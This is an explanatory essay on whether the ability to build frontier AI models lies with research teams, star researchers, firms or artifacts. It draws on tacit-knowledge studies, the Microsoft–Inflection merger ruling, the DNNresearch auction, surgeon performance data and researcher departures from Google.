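# Do research teams, rather than firms or models, carry frontier AI capability?

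## The question: where the ability to build a frontier model sits

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system that performs at or near the best level available when it appears. A small number of organisations, usually called frontier labs, train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers often move between these labs, alone or with colleagues, and several newer labs began when a group left an older one. This raises the question of whether the ability to build a frontier model lies with the researchers, the companies that employ and equip them, or the models they produce.

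Capability here means the ability to build the next frontier model, not the abilities of an existing one. Someone who copies a finished model can run it without knowing how to build its successor. Where this ability sits matters to governments that want to stop it from spreading, because they need to know what to guard. It also matters to courts and competition authorities, which have to decide what a company loses or gains when researchers change jobs. It may affect whether a lab's safety habits outlast the people who formed them.

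### What building a model involves

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that lets anyone download its models, describes at length how it built one in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The company estimated that the model was roughly three to six months behind the state of the art in reasoning, which is close enough for the paper to serve as a guide to how frontier models are built.

A lab starts by gathering text and code, filtering it, removing duplicates and splitting it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DeepSeek pretrained its larger model on 33 trillion tokens. Pretraining is the long and expensive run in which a model learns to predict the next token. Somebody has to settle the design before that run, and much of the trial and error happens at that stage. DeepSeek tried an existing idea called hyper-connections, which widens the channels that carry information from one layer of the model to the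 next, but found that training often became numerically unstable in models with many layers. Its researchers fixed this by restricting the mixing between channels so that it could not amplify the signal.

Pretraining yields a model that continues text fluently but follows instructions badly, so a second stage of training follows. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding, multi-step tasks and instruction following. Each specialist learned from worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The company then trained a single model to imitate all the specialists, a technique called distillation.

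Researchers evaluate the model throughout, because they need test scores to decide which changes to keep. Every stage also depends on infrastructure, the software that spreads the work over a very large number of chips and recovers when some of them fail. DeepSeek rewrote the code its chips use to exchange data while they calculate, and the new version ran the model 1.5 to 1.73 times faster on general workloads and up to 1.96 times faster on some others. A lab with the same chips but worse code gets less work out of them, so even compute (the chips and data centres) depends partly on people's skill.

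### Who does the work, and how many of them

Some developers publish lists of who did what. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) names 43 contributors to a Korean model: 20 on data, 18 on model engineering, two on computing infrastructure and three on business and compliance. *K2-Horizon* (Babu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 people under pretraining, 17 under later training and 20 under evaluation, and nine of the evaluators also appear in one of the two training groups. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Nakamura, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) credits 17 people on a Japanese project under eleven headings. One of them, Takashi Kodama, appears under ten headings and is the only person named for the method of later training.

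None of these models comes from a leading lab, and the leading labs are much bigger. OpenAI had around 4,500 employees in March 2026, including sales and support staff, and planned to reach roughly 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Dear Hueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026). Headcounts are also hard to compare between companies. Epoch AI, which maintains the *AI Companies* database of staff, revenue and spending, warns that many OpenAI employees hold support jobs whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff, and that companies differ in what they outsource. Depending on who is counted, a model is the work of a few dozen people or several thousand. AI agents now do some of the work too. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each day its human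 researchers work.

### Four candidates

An artifact is anything others can copy without needing its makers, such as code, data, papers, logs of past training runs, and weights (the numbers learned in training that make up a finished model). A star is a researcher whose measured output is far above that of peers. A team is a group of researchers used to working together. The firm is harder to define because it employs the team and owns most of the artifacts. For the comparison to be meaningful, "firm" has to mean what remains after a team leaves: the chips, money, contracts, other staff, routines and company name.

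It can also be hard to separate a star from a team in a small project. A contribution list does not measure output, so it is not evidence that anyone is a star. But if a project has 17 people and one of them is listed under nearly every heading, losing that person might have much the same effect as losing the team. In a company of several thousand, the two losses would have quite different effects.

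### Know-how that is not in the files

Copying a lab's files would not transfer everything the lab knows about building a frontier model. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people ride bicycles without being able to state the rules they follow. Such know-how is called tacit knowledge, and in ordinary use the term also covers things that people could write down but have not.

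DeepSeek's own account gives small examples of knowledge that stays with the people who watched the training runs. Its method for stabilizing training repeats one calculation twenty times, and the company explains the number only as "a practical value". The account also omits some minor design details and refers readers to the published code for them. An outsider can learn from the code how many times the loop runs, but not which other values the researchers tried or what an unstable run looks like in its first hours.

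Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, call frontier AI knowledge "highly tacit and fast-moving" and argue that companies acquire it by working closely with people who have it. They identified about 2,000 leading AI scientists, followed some 22,000 of their former students and postdoctoral researchers in the United States, and found productivity gains of 8 to 13 percent at the firms that hired them. This fits the idea that valuable knowledge moves with people. It is weaker evidence about frontier labs, because the firms come from many industries and most only use or adapt AI. Firms that were already improving may also have been better at attracting these researchers.

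It is unclear how much of this know-how could be written down. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for software that shares knowledge inside organisations, says most tacit knowledge goes unshared because people are too busy to spell it out, or because they work in settings, especially remote ones, where informal exchanges don't happen. It attributes less to deliberate hoarding. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) demonstrates that language models can recover part of what experts know by learning from their decisions. If that works in AI research, some of what is now only in people's heads could be turned into an artifact with fairly little effort. Neither work is about people who train frontier models, though, and there is little time to record knowledge that goes stale in months.

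Economists sort know-how by where it keeps its value. The distinction goes back to Gary Becker's *Human Capital* (1964). General human capital raises a person's output at any employer, as knowing how to diagnose a failing training run does. Firm-specific capital raises it at one employer only, and familiarity with a lab's private codebase is a fair example. Later work added team-specific capital, which raises a person's output only alongside particular colleagues: knowing whose hunches about data to trust, say, or who will spot a certain kind of bug. In the simplest version a researcher's output is

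*output = g + f + t*

where *g* is the general part, *f* the firm-specific part and *t* the team-specific part. A researcher who leaves alone keeps *g* and loses the rest. Colleagues who leave together, in what is called a lift-out, keep *g* and *t*. The categories shift over time. When DeepSeek published its faster chip-communication code, engineers elsewhere could learn it, and skill with it became more general and less specific to DeepSeek.

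### What "the team has it" could mean

Shared experience is easy to confuse with cohesion. Shared experience is the time members of a group have spent working together, which researchers can measure in months of joint employment or number of coauthored papers. Cohesion is how strongly the members are bound to one another and to the task. Two people can share an office for five years and dislike each other, while a group formed last month around a strong conviction can be very cohesive.

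Shared experience is more likely than cohesion to be the source of *t*, since learning a colleague's strengths takes time. Cohesion probably matters more for whether people leave together and stay together afterwards. Staff at the fastest-growing labs must have little shared experience. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* calculates from Epoch AI's figures that OpenAI's staff grows 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's threefold. At a threefold rate, at least two thirds of the staff have been there for less than a year. The core researchers may well have worked together for much longer, which a company-wide average hides.

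People who say that teams carry frontier capability may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that a team has some ability beyond its members' individual skills, which economists have looked for by following inventors after a co-inventor died. A stronger claim is that the team keeps this ability when it changes employer. The strongest is that this ability is enough for the team to build a frontier model without what its old firm supplied. Each claim requires the weaker ones to be true, but evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. For example, a team may work well together only on its old employer's codebase, or it may keep its way of working anywhere but be unable to build a frontier model without chips.

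### Four tests

Suppose an outside group of competent researchers received a lab's weights, code, data and logs, and had comparable compute. If the group could build a successor as good as the lab's own in the same time, the ability to build a frontier model would lie in those materials. Open releases are partial versions of this test. DeepSeek published its weights, a long report and some of its code, but a full test would also include the training data and records of failed runs. The result also depends on who receives the materials, since a strong team may succeed where a weak one would not.

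A star researcher's move between firms tests whether capability sits with the individual. The comparison should cover the output of the star and of the colleagues at both firms, before and after the move. But stars choose where to go, and they tend to choose places that are already improving. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows the limits of large data sets here. It used about 535 million employment records to map moves by AI workers between firms from 2010 to 2022. A firm one standard deviation more central in that network had an enterprise value about 2.3 percent higher the following year, with the size of its AI workforce held constant. That fits the study's starting premise that know-how moves with workers. But the study counted moves one at a time, so it can't distinguish ten colleagues who left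 together from ten unconnected people. Market value is also a weak proxy for the ability to train a model.

A lift-out moves the whole team and so tests whether its capability moves with it. Comparing lift-outs with solo moves by similar people should reveal *t*. Similar people are hard to find, because groups that leave together are probably more cohesive and often have investors waiting. British regulators treated one such move, Microsoft's hiring of the team at Inflection, an AI startup, as a kind of merger.

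The last test is whether a lab that loses a team still produces its next model on schedule. If it does, the firm had what it needed without that team. Ordinary turnover, such as the five of 43 A.X K2 contributors who had a different affiliation by the time Baek and colleagues published, is too mild to count. The test requires a team to leave all at once, and it should be applied to a model started after they left, because any model already in training is partly their work.

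All four tests need a time limit. A lab that takes an extra year to rebuild what it lost may no longer be at the frontier, because six months separates the leaders from the followers.

### A worked example with invented numbers

In the sum *g + f + t*, each part adds a fixed amount, but inputs to a frontier model do not combine that way. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a lab's research output, on an arbitrary scale, depends on whether it has a strong team and whether it has large-scale compute.

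| | Without compute | With compute |
|---|---|---|
| Without the team | 3 | 30 |
| With the team | 10 | 100 |

The team raises output from 3 to 10 in a lab with no compute, and from 30 to 100 in a lab that already has compute. The same people add ten times as much in the second lab, 70 rather than 7. Compute also adds more when the team is there, 90 rather than 27.

One way to get a single figure for each input is to average its contribution over the orders in which the inputs could be added. Economists call the result the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It is (7 + 70) / 2 = 38.5 for the team and (27 + 90) / 2 = 58.5 for compute, which together make 97, the full rise from 3 to 100. These figures are a poor measure of where capability sits, because most of the rise belongs to neither input alone. If their separate effects simply added up, having both would give 3 + 7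 + 27 = 37. The other 63 points appear only when team and compute are together, and the Shapley value splits them equally by convention.

In this example, the team multiplies output by 3.3 with or without compute, and compute multiplies it by ten with or without the team. But even a large multiplier gives very little when applied to almost nothing. The team and compute are complements, meaning each raises the other's value, so it makes no sense to ask which one holds the capability.

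The question of which input is scarce, however, does have an answer. If the output is money, and several firms own idle compute but only one team knows how to use it, the firms will bid against one another until the team collects about 70 and the winning firm keeps 30, which is what it could have made alone. If there are several equally good teams and one owner of compute, a team gets about 10 and the owner keeps 90. The table is the same in both cases, and only the number of substitutes differs. The useful question about any lab is therefore which of its inputs is scarce and slow to replace. The answer can change within a few years as chips come onto the market or know-how appears in published code.

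## The view that capability lives in the team

People who hold this view think the input that takes longest to replace is a group that has already built a frontier model together. Any lab with enough money can buy chips, and code and papers describe the last model. But the group remembers what it tried while building that model and has opinions about what to try next, and it takes those memories and opinions with it when it leaves.

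*Researchers United*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist, makes a version of this case. An AI technologist had told the author that "maybe 100 people in the world" knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The author accepted that the number had grown, but still thought that losing staff could be fatal to an AI lab but not to a company like Airbnb, where thousands of people could do most of the jobs. Staff at one lab had already used this power to get their chief executive reinstated, by threatening to leave together after the board fired the chief executive.

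This is mostly an argument about scarce individuals. If 100 people each have the ability, a lab needs only some of them, in any combination. The author concedes that executives control the training budgets, which run to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. For the team view to hold, a group must also be able to do things the same people could not do if a lab hired them one by one. Supporters of the view can point to several ways this might happen.

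### Knowing who knows what

In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues introduced the idea of transactive memory, a shared system for storing and finding information across several people's heads. In a training group, one person might remember how a data filter went wrong last year and another might know which chips tend to fail, so members can rely on each other's knowledge if they know whom to ask. Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, warn that the definition requires more than knowing "who knows what". Members must also know different things and have working habits for sending new information to the right person and getting it back. According to Argote and Ren (2012), researchers recognise such a system when members specialise, trust each other's knowledge and work together smoothly, and studies have linked it to better performance in consulting, product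 assembly and software development.

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, trained people to assemble a radio, either in groups or alone. A week later everyone built one in a group of three. Those trained together stayed in the same group, while those trained alone joined new ones. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios, and the researchers concluded from videotapes that transactive memory was the main reason. This is fairly direct evidence for *t*, the team-specific part of a person's output, because everyone learned the same task and the groups differed in whether their members had learned it together.

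An experiment on couples suggests a way to destroy the advantage. Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, recruited 59 dating couples, kept some together and paired the members of others with strangers. Each pair studied 64 sentences in silence, expecting to be tested together. The experimenters told some pairs which topics each partner should remember. They then counted the items that at least one partner recalled.

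| | No topics assigned | Topics assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Real couples | 31.4 | 23.8 |
| Strangers | 27.6 | 30.1 |

When no division of labour was imposed, the couples did better than the strangers, although the difference was barely statistically significant. When one was imposed, the couples did much worse, apparently because it clashed with the one they already had. If the same holds for researchers, a company that hires a team and then spreads it across departments could lose the capability it paid for.

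Training a model is very different from the sentence and radio tasks. A group of 40 people has 780 pairs, and nobody learns the strengths of 39 colleagues in a week. That could widen an established group's lead, since strangers would need longer to catch up, or narrow it, if large groups rely on job titles and managers instead of memory. A meta-analysis, *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, found that the link between what teams know collectively and how they perform varies with the type of team and how much members depend on each other's work. Members of a training group depend on each other heavily, because a change to the data or the architecture can break something in the infrastructure.

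Transactive memory can also do harm. Lewis and Herndon describe a laboratory study in which groups that had lost one member and gained another kept using their old division of labour and performed worse. Groups coached to reflect on what they now knew did better than groups whose membership had never changed. This matters for lift-outs, which rarely bring everyone, and it suggests that a group can rebuild some of *t* quickly if prompted. Studies of Wall Street analysts who changed banks with or without their colleagues are closer to the case of AI researchers than these experiments are.

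### Shorthand, failed runs and trust

Colleagues who have been through several training runs together can refer to a whole episode in a few words. If someone says that a loss curve, which tracks the model's prediction error during training, looks like last spring's, anyone who was there will know the probable cause and a remedy, but a new hire won't. Wegner's couples had a similar shared understanding, which let them divide the work without speaking.

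A group also remembers what did not work. If a lab tries ten changes and publishes only the one that succeeded, a newcomer who wants to improve on it doesn't know about the nine failures and may repeat them. Logs preserve some of this knowledge, but often not why the researchers gave up on an idea or whether they thought it might work at a larger scale. The advantage belongs less to the team if the lab keeps very good records, because those would hold much of the same knowledge.

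Trust saves time when evidence is thin. When an engineer thinks an expensive run has gone wrong, colleagues who trust the engineer's judgment can stop it the same day. Without that trust, they will want more tests while the chips sit idle or the bad run continues. Trust also affects whether know-how spreads. Physicists in the West could not match a Moscow group's measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps ringing. The Russians hung their crystals on silk thread greased with pig fat, and the exact technique was too subtle to describe. The Western groups succeeded only after physicists from Glasgow had visited Moscow, a Moscow physicist had visited Glasgow, and the two sides had come to trust each other.

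### The laser nobody could build from papers

The best-known study of this problem, the sociologist Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), concerns the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in early 1968 but did not announce it until 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

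Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was considerable by then. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges. Staff exchanges accounted for four of the twelve links he mapped. Personal connections also shaped who learned from whom. Six of the links grew out of earlier exchanges of information, five came from direct or indirect acquaintance, and only one began with a letter to a stranger.

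Contact was necessary but did not guarantee success. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up. Visitors often had to return because the people with a working laser did not know which of its features mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible to do. A third laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

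Collins explained one typical failure decades later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how long the wires should be. People who worked from the diagram left the heavy capacitor on the bench, so the long lead up to the top electrode had too much inductance (a tendency to resist sudden changes in current) for the laser to fire. People who had visited a working laboratory built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

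The laser case is useful to supporters of the team view because the laser was cheap, simple and openly published, yet the ability to build one spread only through personal contact. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser, and both failed. Sociologists have made a similar argument about nuclear weapons design.

But the study supports the view that skill lives in people rather than papers more clearly than the view that it lives in teams, since a single visiting student or fellow could carry it from one laboratory to another. Some of the information missing from publications was also secret rather than tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and several scientists admitted to answering visitors' questions without volunteering more. Frontier labs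 have the same motive for secrecy, and people could write down the know-how they withhold. Collins acknowledged that he had chosen a field unusually well suited to his argument, because it was new and experimental. In a 2010 book, which Taber reviewed, he argued that society as a whole holds an important kind of collective tacit knowledge, which would mean that a small group draws on knowledge it does not own.

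Laboratories that only wanted the beam could also do without the skill. Two Canadian firms began selling finished lasers, and a British laboratory that had failed to build its own bought one. It could then run its experiments, much as a company with a copy of a model's weights can run the model, but it had not learned to build a laser.

### Microsoft and Inflection

In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide whether a company can acquire a business by hiring its team. The business was Inflection, which Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman had founded two years earlier, and which trained its own models and ran a chatbot called Pi. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues, though it had actually hired almost all of Inflection's staff. The CMA opened a merger inquiry in July and decided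 the case on 4 September. It published its full reasoning, without the headcounts and sums of money, in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024).

Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft's consumer AI division and Simonyan its chief scientist. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to all of Inflection's intellectual property on models and chatbots, and for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring. It increased Inflection's credit line and obtained access to computing clusters. Microsoft agreed to have some of the former employees give Inflection technical support for a transitional period. Inflection kept Pi, its models and ownership of its intellectual property. It appointed a new chief executive and shifted its focus to business customers.

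British merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common control, and it defines an enterprise as all or part of a business's activities. A buyer that gets only "bare assets" has not acquired an enterprise. In a 2015 case about the ferry operator SeaFrance, the Supreme Court held that a buyer acquires an enterprise if it gets more than it could have got by buying equipment and hiring people separately, and the extra comes from the assets having worked together in the old business. For a group of employees, that extra is close to what economists call team-specific capital.

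Microsoft argued that it had acquired bare assets. It said that the employees who left had each chosen to resign and accept an individual offer, and that others had stayed or gone elsewhere. It said that no offer depended on anyone else's acceptance and that no minimum number had to accept. Microsoft said it had wanted the licence only so that its new staff could use what they knew without being sued. It also argued that Inflection's consumer and business products depended on each other, and that this combined business had not continued inside Microsoft, where the new staff worked on Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant. It said Inflection still controlled the future of its products.

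The CMA found that the core of the team had moved, whatever contracts the employees had signed. It considered Microsoft's readiness to take anyone who would come normal in a competitive market for AI staff. Microsoft had also made its offers conditional on first getting the promise not to sue. The regulator concluded that acquiring the core team and its know-how "would be sufficient in itself to constitute the acquisition of an enterprise". The licence reinforced that conclusion, which did not depend on the computing clusters. If Microsoft had assembled the same assets from several sources, it would not have had a team with established projects, shared know-how and ways of working, ready to start on its products immediately.

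Microsoft came close to the team view when it argued to the CMA that the market was competitive. It said that AI teams had successfully moved between established companies and startups that then became strong competitors, and that the teams making such moves would probably get larger. Several other firms have since done similar deals, known as reverse acquihires, in which a company hires a startup's key people and licenses its technology without buying the startup.

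### Why a model goes stale without its makers

On know-how, the CMA reasoned that each generation of models brought large gains in performance, so a model that nobody improved would soon fall behind. Inflection's intellectual property would probably lose value unless a team with the right expertise kept developing the products. The CMA therefore placed the development team "at the core of any business seeking to develop" models or chatbots.

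If a leading lab stopped improving its best model today and everyone else kept their pace, a follower as far behind as DeepSeek is estimated to be would catch up in roughly three to six months. The lab's model would still be useful, but it would no longer be at the frontier.

This shows that a lab needs a team, but not that it needs the team that built the last model. New staff with the old code and data might do as well after a few months, and the regulator did not measure how long that would take. The Inflection case is suggestive but hard to interpret. The company kept its models and code but still needed help from the people who had left. By August it was limiting free use of Pi to reduce strain on its computing resources. But it was also changing its business, and Microsoft had gained access to computing clusters as part of the deal.

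The ruling is also narrower than the team view. The CMA asked whether activities had continued under a new owner, and answered largely from board papers, internal documents and what the parties told it. Less than six months had passed, so it could not compare what the team built at Microsoft with what it would have built at Inflection. It also did not need to separate the value of the people from the value of the licence, since both had gone to Microsoft.

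The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor. Pi had less than 5 percent of UK visits to the 14 chatbots the CMA compared, ranked tenth and was not gaining share. Many rivals did not know the company well enough to assess it. Potential customers saw nothing in its models that they could not get elsewhere. One unnamed witness said the Inflection team had a strong reputation but other teams were just as strong. In the terms of the previous section's worked example, Inflection's team may have carried the company's capability without being scarce.

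### An auction for three people

A much earlier sale involved a team that buyers did consider scarce. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, formed DNNresearch with two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. The company had no product and no plans for one. Cade Metz tells the story in *Genius Makers* (2021). Google, Microsoft, Baidu and the London startup DeepMind bid by email that December, during a research conference at Lake Tahoe. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million and chose Google. The sale became public in March 2013.

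The three had just won an annual image-recognition contest. Their neural network, now called AlexNet, failed to include the right label among its top five guesses for 15.3 percent of images, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. They had trained it in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games, so the bidders were not paying for computing power. Nor were they paying to learn the method, which the three were presenting in a paper at the same conference. Apart from any rights the company held in its software, the buyer paid $44 million for three people and the work they might do next.

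Buyers can overpay, because the most optimistic bidder wins an auction. Suppose four bidders' estimates scatter independently around the true value with a standard deviation of $10 million, and each bids up to its own estimate. Bidding stops when the second most optimistic drops out, on average about $3 million above the true value. That is a small error on a price of $44 million. Hinton also stopped the auction while Google and Baidu were both still interested, so the price was probably below what one of them would have paid. A shared error is more worrying. If all four bidders were overexcited about neural networks, competition between them would not correct it. Part of the price may also have been for keeping the three researchers away from a rival.

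The price is evidence that well-informed buyers thought most of the value was in the people, since they already had the paper and employed researchers who could read it. If they had wanted only the published method, they could have waited. Within a year Clarifai, a startup founded by Matthew Zeiler of New York University, had won the same contest with an error rate below 12 percent, using a network that built on AlexNet.

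The price also does not show whether the buyers wanted a team or a star, because it covered all three researchers. Their later work is better evidence. Sutskever's best-known work at Google was a 2014 method for translating text with neural networks. He wrote it with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, neither of whom came from DNNresearch, and by the end of the following year he had left to help found OpenAI.

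## The view that capability lives in the firm

When Sutskever left Google at the end of 2015, the company kept its data centres, its money and most of its other researchers. Eighteen months later, eight people there published the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Supporters of the firm view see this as the normal pattern. In their view, researchers come and go, and a company that can equip and replace them keeps producing strong models.

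### What a team has to leave behind

Compute is the most obvious thing researchers can't take with them when they leave a firm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, totaled the 2026 capital spending plans of five large technology companies at as much as $828 billion. Two AI labs that opened in the same year have raised far less.

| Company | Money |
|---|---|
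| Amazon | $220 billion, planned for 2026 |
| Alphabet (Google) | up to $205 billion, planned for 2026 |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion, planned for 2026 |
| Meta | up to $145 billion, planned for 2026 |
| SpaceX, including xAI | up to $88 billion, planned for 2026 |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion, raised since August |
| Mirendil | $1.2 billion, raised since June |

Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) put its staff at 43. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led a team at Google DeepMind, runs Mirendil, which raised its money in two rounds, according to *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026). The four largest spenders spent more than $210 billion between July and September, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). At that rate, they spend $1.2 billion in about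 thirteen hours.

The comparison overstates the gap somewhat. Much of the big companies' spending serves cloud customers, and some of Amazon's goes on warehouses. New labs also rent chips instead of buying them. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, $1.2 billion would rent about 46,000 chips for a year, with nothing left for salaries. That would support serious research, but the lab would have to raise the money again the next year.

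Capital is also less tied to the old employer than chips are. Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop, and Google invested in Mirendil. A company that loses researchers can therefore buy a share in whatever they do next. Spending on equipment and buildings strains even the giants. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that four of the five spent more on these in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

Users also stay with a lab when its researchers leave. Their requests show the lab where its model fails, and it can turn those failures into tests and training tasks. Their subscriptions help pay for the next training run. The lab also keeps its data, code and logs, and its lawyers may object if former staff reuse what they learned. Microsoft paid Inflection partly to avoid such objections.

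Internal tools look like a weaker advantage than they did a few years ago. Dean says that within days of launching, Discovery Loop had built its own software for storing files, tracking changes to code, scheduling jobs across a cluster of chips and supporting AI coding agents. Dean and another founder, Sanjay Ghemawat, had designed much of the equivalent software at Google two decades earlier. Google still has its tools, but two of the people who knew best how to build them have left. Dean also says the company's productivity per person is at least ten times what its staff have seen elsewhere. He doesn't name the metrics, the post is also a recruitment notice, and the company hasn't yet shown that it can train a frontier model.

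### Routines that outlast the people

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter supplied the theory behind the firm view in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They argued that most of a firm's working knowledge is stored in its routines, or regular ways of doing things, and that the firm retains this knowledge by using it. They compared routines to the tacit skills that Polanyi described in individuals. Each person knows how to respond to what others do, and nobody needs to understand the whole. When someone leaves, the replacement learns the job partly from what everyone else expects.

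In an AI lab, a routine might be a rule that any change to a model's design must beat the current design at three increasing sizes before it goes into the main training run. New hires will follow the rule without knowing which failed run led to it. A departing team can copy the rule in an afternoon, but the team would still need trustworthy baselines, a record of earlier comparisons and colleagues who know when a narrow win is just noise.

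Routines last only while people keep performing them, though. A firm can keep its routines when people leave one at a time, because those who remain teach them to newcomers, but if thirty leave in a week, there might be nobody left to learn from. Old routines can also hold a firm back when the technology changes.

Staff who leave a firm still take some of the capability its habits produced. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, traced moves by AI workers among more than 16,000 US companies from 2010 to 2023. Companies became more productive when they hired from firms that had invested in AI, but the gain was significant only when the previous employer had few layers of management or worked through quick prototypes and experiments. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the broader skills that people acquire in such places. On that account, the firm forms the capability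 and then loses part of it to the companies that hire its staff. Most of these companies use AI in ordinary business, so the result may not hold for frontier labs.

### Surgeons with two hospitals

If firms matter in this way, the same person should do better work in one organisation than in another. Comparing people before and after a job change is a poor test, because they gain experience in the meantime. *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003) avoids this problem by studying heart surgeons who worked at several hospitals at once. The surgeons were mostly contractors, while the nurses, anaesthetists and technicians each worked for a single hospital.

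The data covered more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995, by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In an average quarter about 30 percent of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital. Huckman and Pisano estimated each patient's chance of dying in hospital with an equation of this form:

*log odds of death = a + b × (surgeon's cases here) + c × (surgeon's cases elsewhere) + controls*

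Both case counts came from the previous quarter. The controls included how ill the patient was and, in most versions, the past death rates of the surgeon and the hospital. If skill were fully portable, *b* and *c* would be equal, because an operation at another hospital would be as useful for practice as one at the same hospital.

In Huckman and Pisano's basic model, the coefficient on a surgeon's recent cases was −0.0111 for cases at the same hospital and −0.0007 for cases elsewhere. About 18 more cases at the same hospital in the previous quarter were associated with a fall of 0.34 percentage points in the risk of death, from a typical risk of 1.8 percent. Ten more cases elsewhere were associated with a fall of 0.01 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. One surgeon had a risk-adjusted death rate of 0.7 percent over 143 cases at one hospital and 3.6 percent over 74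 cases at another, though Huckman and Pisano chose that example because it was stark.

The estimate for cases elsewhere is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.010 to +0.009, which comes close to the figure for the home hospital. The difference between *b* and *c* had a p-value of 0.03, but this rose to 0.13 once the researchers controlled for the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass cases, a rough measure of the surgeon's power to demand the best staff. They also calculated that if surgeons who split their cases between hospitals moved all their patients to their main hospital, about 12 of 598 deaths a year would be prevented.

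*Provider-hospital "fit" and patient outcomes* (2011), a study of Massachusetts surgeons from 2002 to 2004, also found that particular pairings of surgeon and hospital affected results, beyond the quality of either. Differences between patients generally accounted for more of the variation.

These results are good evidence against the idea that a star performs equally well anywhere, but they are less useful for deciding whether capability lies in the firm or the team. When a surgeon operates at a different hospital, two terms in the sum *g + f + t* change: the hospital's equipment and procedures (*f*) and the familiar people around the operating table (*t*). Huckman and Pisano acknowledged that they could not tell which mattered. A better test would move the whole operating team to another hospital, as some Wall Street analysts moved between banks with their colleagues.

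### Google without the Transformer's authors

All eight researchers who wrote the Transformer paper had left Google by the end of summer 2023, most of them to start companies. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which is built on a Transformer, in November 2022, and Bard, Google's hurried reply in early 2023, was clearly weaker. In December 2023 Google released Gemini, whose largest version roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4. Google had caught up, or nearly, within months of losing the last of the eight.

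Google still had its own chips and many other researchers, and that April it had merged its two AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. The eight had also scattered to different projects well before the last of them left, so Google lost gifted individuals but not a group that was building the next model. It lost no secret either, since anyone could read the paper.

Google acted as if such people were hard to replace. In 2024 it reportedly paid around $2.7 billion to bring back one of the eight, Noam Shazeer, along with some of the researchers from the startup Character.AI, according to The Next Web's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI*. Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini, and in March 2025 a new version took first place on a widely used public ranking of chatbots. The price is some evidence against the firm view, but it also makes sense if people and compute are complements,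 since few other buyers had enough chips to make a researcher worth that much.

In June 2026 Shazeer announced a move to OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, said he was leaving for Anthropic (Axios, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, 2026). By August Dean had also left, as had Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, Sutskever's co-authors on the 2014 translation method. Dean, Shazeer and Vinyals had led Gemini's technical work together.

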